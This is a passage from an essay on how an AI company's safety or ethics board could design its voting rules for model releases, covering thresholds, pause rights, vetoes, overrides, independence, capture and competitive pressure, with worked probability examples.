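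One remedy Moldovanu and Rosar examine is to require majorities in two consecutive votes. A board deciding whether to publish a model's weights could vote twice, several months apart, and host the model in between. The gap could delay a good decision, but it would also produce evidence from real use. They also propose a rule that often avoids unnecessary delay, under which either side wins for good if its margin is large enough, and otherwise the group votes again.

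### Should it be easier to stop a system than to release it?

In *Learning While Voting*, Strulovici (2009) shows that a group trying out a risky option tends to give up on it too early under any fixed voting rule when members only gradually find out whether they benefit. Members fear that the winners will lock them into something that hurts them, or that the losers will end something that has begun to help them. Requiring unanimity to continue removes the first fear but makes the second worse.

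His solution is to raise the number of votes needed to continue over time, on a schedule the group agrees at the start. If the option is good, it should benefit more people as time passes. A board of nine could, for example, require four votes to continue a pilot after one month, five after three months and seven after six. The number of votes needed to end the pilot would then fall from six to three.

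In *Collective experimentation*, Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2020) tested a simplified version of this problem in the laboratory and found that simple majority worked better than the rule that was best in theory. That rule banned votes in the middle of the trial, so the experiment did not test a rising threshold directly. The result is still a reason to run a pilot before adopting a complicated schedule.

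Messner and Polborn seem to support the opposite conclusion, since they find that a group able to undo a project should still need a supermajority to do so. But they assume that starting and stopping require the same majority, so their result doesn't show that an easier way to stop would be worse. Their voters also change sides because their interests have changed, whereas safety reviewers are more likely to change sides because they have learned something. A rule that makes stopping difficult would prevent the board from using that information.

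Two members should be able to pause a service for a couple of weeks, but not end it. Suppose a board released a system after a 7–2 vote, with odds of 1,024 to 1 that it was safe. Two new independent warnings would reduce the odds to 64 to 1, below the required 100 to 1. But if all nine members tested a safe system again, there would be a 56% chance of at least two false warnings.

During the pause, the other seven can run their own tests. If the original evidence still applies, four reassuring results out of nine are enough to resume, because the combined odds would be 256 to 1. If the warnings show that the original tests missed something, such as a model behaving differently with real users, the earlier approvals are weak evidence, and the board should require seven approvals again.

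An approval can also have an expiry date, so that one member can't keep a released model in service by vetoing its withdrawal. If the approval expires after six months, the model is withdrawn by default unless those who want to keep it in service win another vote. The expiry date makes planning harder for customers, so the board would need to review the model well before then.

### Choices beyond the number of votes

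#### A list of options

A board that can choose among several kinds of release can avoid the deadlock that a yes-or-no vote may cause. It can also set a different threshold for each option, such as three approvals out of five for trusted partners, four for a hosted public service and five for published weights. Schuett and colleagues describe a staged release, in which a company first publishes a smaller model and releases larger ones only if it sees no meaningful misuse, as OpenAI did with an early model, GPT-2.

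Members may compromise on an option in the middle of the list even when the evidence justifies a refusal. Striking options, or choosing from the proportional veto core, protects members from their worst option but doesn't guarantee that the board can refuse every release. A board dealing with severe risks should therefore be able to reject the whole list.

#### Reasons in writing

If a block comes with a written reason, the developer knows what to fix and others can check whether the fix worked. A written reason also helps them distinguish a reproduced fault from a general worry. Rough consensus at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) depends on such explanations.

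A reviewer may notice a real problem before she can explain it, so the board could allow a short pause without reasons but require a written case for anything longer. She may word that case defensively if she expects to see it in court. A detailed account of a vulnerability could also help an attacker, so the board could keep dangerous details out of the public version.

#### Time limits

A deadline prevents members from blocking a release simply by never reaching a decision. What happens when it passes determines who benefits from delay:

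| If the deadline passes | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|
| The system is released | The developer |
| The system stays blocked | Members who oppose the release |
| Another body decides | Whichever side that body favours |

Automatic release is risky because the developer controls much of the evidence. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company could provide information late or bury important facts in long documents. The review period should therefore start only when the board agrees it has everything it needs. If the model's weights would be published, the safer default is no release. For a hosted system, access for a few trusted partners may be a reasonable default if the board has already found this acceptable.

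The board must also be able to meet when it needs to. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board can't respond properly to an emergency if it can hold special meetings only at the company's request. They add that setting the quorum (the minimum number of members who must take part) too high can bias a board towards inaction.

#### Overrides

An override protects the company from a single mistaken or unreasonable member. The simplest version lets a large majority of the board set aside a veto, but whether it should depends on the evidence behind the veto. Suppose eight members approve and one objects. If all nine ran ordinary tests that are right 80% of the time, the odds that the system is safe are 16,384 to 1, and the majority should override the objector. But suppose each member instead searched for a fatal flaw, with a 20% chance of finding one if it exists and a 1% chance of a false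 alarm. If only the objector reports a flaw, the system is 22% likely to be safe.

A body with its own experts can examine the flaw instead of counting votes. Schuett and colleagues suggest that the company's directors could override the ethics board by the same majority the board reached. If seven of nine board members voted to block a release, for instance, seven of nine directors would have to vote to allow it. This is much stricter than letting the chief executive decide alone, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. But directors also have commercial duties, so they should at least publish each override and their reasons.

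#### A limited number of vetoes

If each member has only one veto a year, she has a reason to save it for a serious case. Unlimited vetoes are more likely to become routine.

A limit can allow too many vetoes or too few. A board of nine with one veto each could still block nine releases a year, which may be all of them. Once members have used their vetoes, the developer can submit its riskiest system, and it can use the vetoes up sooner by submitting weak proposals early. A member who vetoes a release in March because of a fatal flaw should still be able to veto another if she finds one in December. It would be better to limit only vetoes that members can't support with evidence. Majority rule with a veto is another way to keep mild doubts from blocking a release.

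#### Members the developer cannot appoint or remove

To keep members independent, Schuett and colleagues recommend that members be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never because others disagree with their decisions. They also suggest that a separate committee could choose the first members, and the board could then choose their successors.

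The number of independent seats should depend on the voting rule. If a release needs seven votes out of nine, three members can block it, so at least three should be independent of the developer. With only two, the developer's seven appointees could approve anything. A fourth would let the independent members block a release even if one of them were ill or had been won over.

A board's independence also depends on how it is funded. Schuett and colleagues cite Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays several years of the board's funding into a trust in advance, so it can't easily threaten to cut the budget after an unwelcome decision.

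Outsiders often know less about the systems than employees do, and few qualified people can work on a board full-time. A board that chooses its own successors may also become narrow or complacent. Appointments can go wrong from the start, as when Google closed an AI advisory council a week after announcing it, after protests about some members. A board of employees and outsiders can combine inside knowledge with independence if the outsiders can question staff and order their own tests.

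According to Schuett and colleagues, a company can sign a contract that makes an external board's decisions binding, but the board can't physically force the company to comply. The worst legal consequence the company faces is liability for breaking the contract. They also expect many companies to refuse to give a board this much power.

### Capture, blame and competition

Foreign powers could block decisions in Poland's Sejm by winning over one member, and a rival could stop a release the same way if a nine-person board had to be unanimous. If seven approvals are enough, the rival needs to win over three members. Lowering the threshold further makes it harder for a rival to corruptly block a release but easier for the developer to corruptly get one approved, since the developer then needs fewer votes. No threshold protects against both, but it can help to have members disclose their financial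 interests and give written reasons, because a corrupt member would have to invent a technical objection that another test wouldn't refute.

A board may also weaken everyone else's sense of responsibility. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board. Suppose a developer's own checks catch 90% of dangerous systems, and a new board catches half of the rest, so that 5% get through. If the developer then relaxes and catches only 70%, the share that gets through rises to 15%, more than the 10% that got through before the board existed. To prevent this, Schuett and colleagues recommend clear expectations and suitable incentives. For example, a named executive could sign a safety case before the board sees the system and remain responsible for it afterwards. The board should test that case instead of writing it.

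Competition is harder to deal with because the board controls only one company. If it blocks a release, customers may switch to a less careful developer. If 60% of would-be users switch to a system that is twice as dangerous per user, the total harm is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it would have been without the block. If only 40% switch, the block reduces the harm by a fifth.

This argument assumes that harm depends on the number of users, but a single attacker with a sufficiently dangerous model might cause a disaster. A second such model gives attackers another opportunity, even if the first is already available. A release can also make rivals less careful. Schuett and colleagues note that Google said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nearly every company can also claim that its rivals are worse, so a board that accepts the claim without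 evidence will rarely block anything.

The board should therefore judge how dangerous the system is and leave concerns about competition to the body that can override it. To override the board, that body would have to argue openly that releasing a system the board considers unsafe would reduce the overall harm. Offering limited access can also keep some customers from switching to a competitor while the company fixes the problem.

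A shared board would deal with the problem more directly. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an external board could work for more than one company, which would also help it build expertise. If the main developers all accepted its decisions, none would lose customers to another by obeying them. However, a shared board could make the same mistake about every company's system, and developers outside the arrangement could still release their systems. Competition authorities might also object to rivals agreeing on what to keep off the market, so the board would probably need government support.
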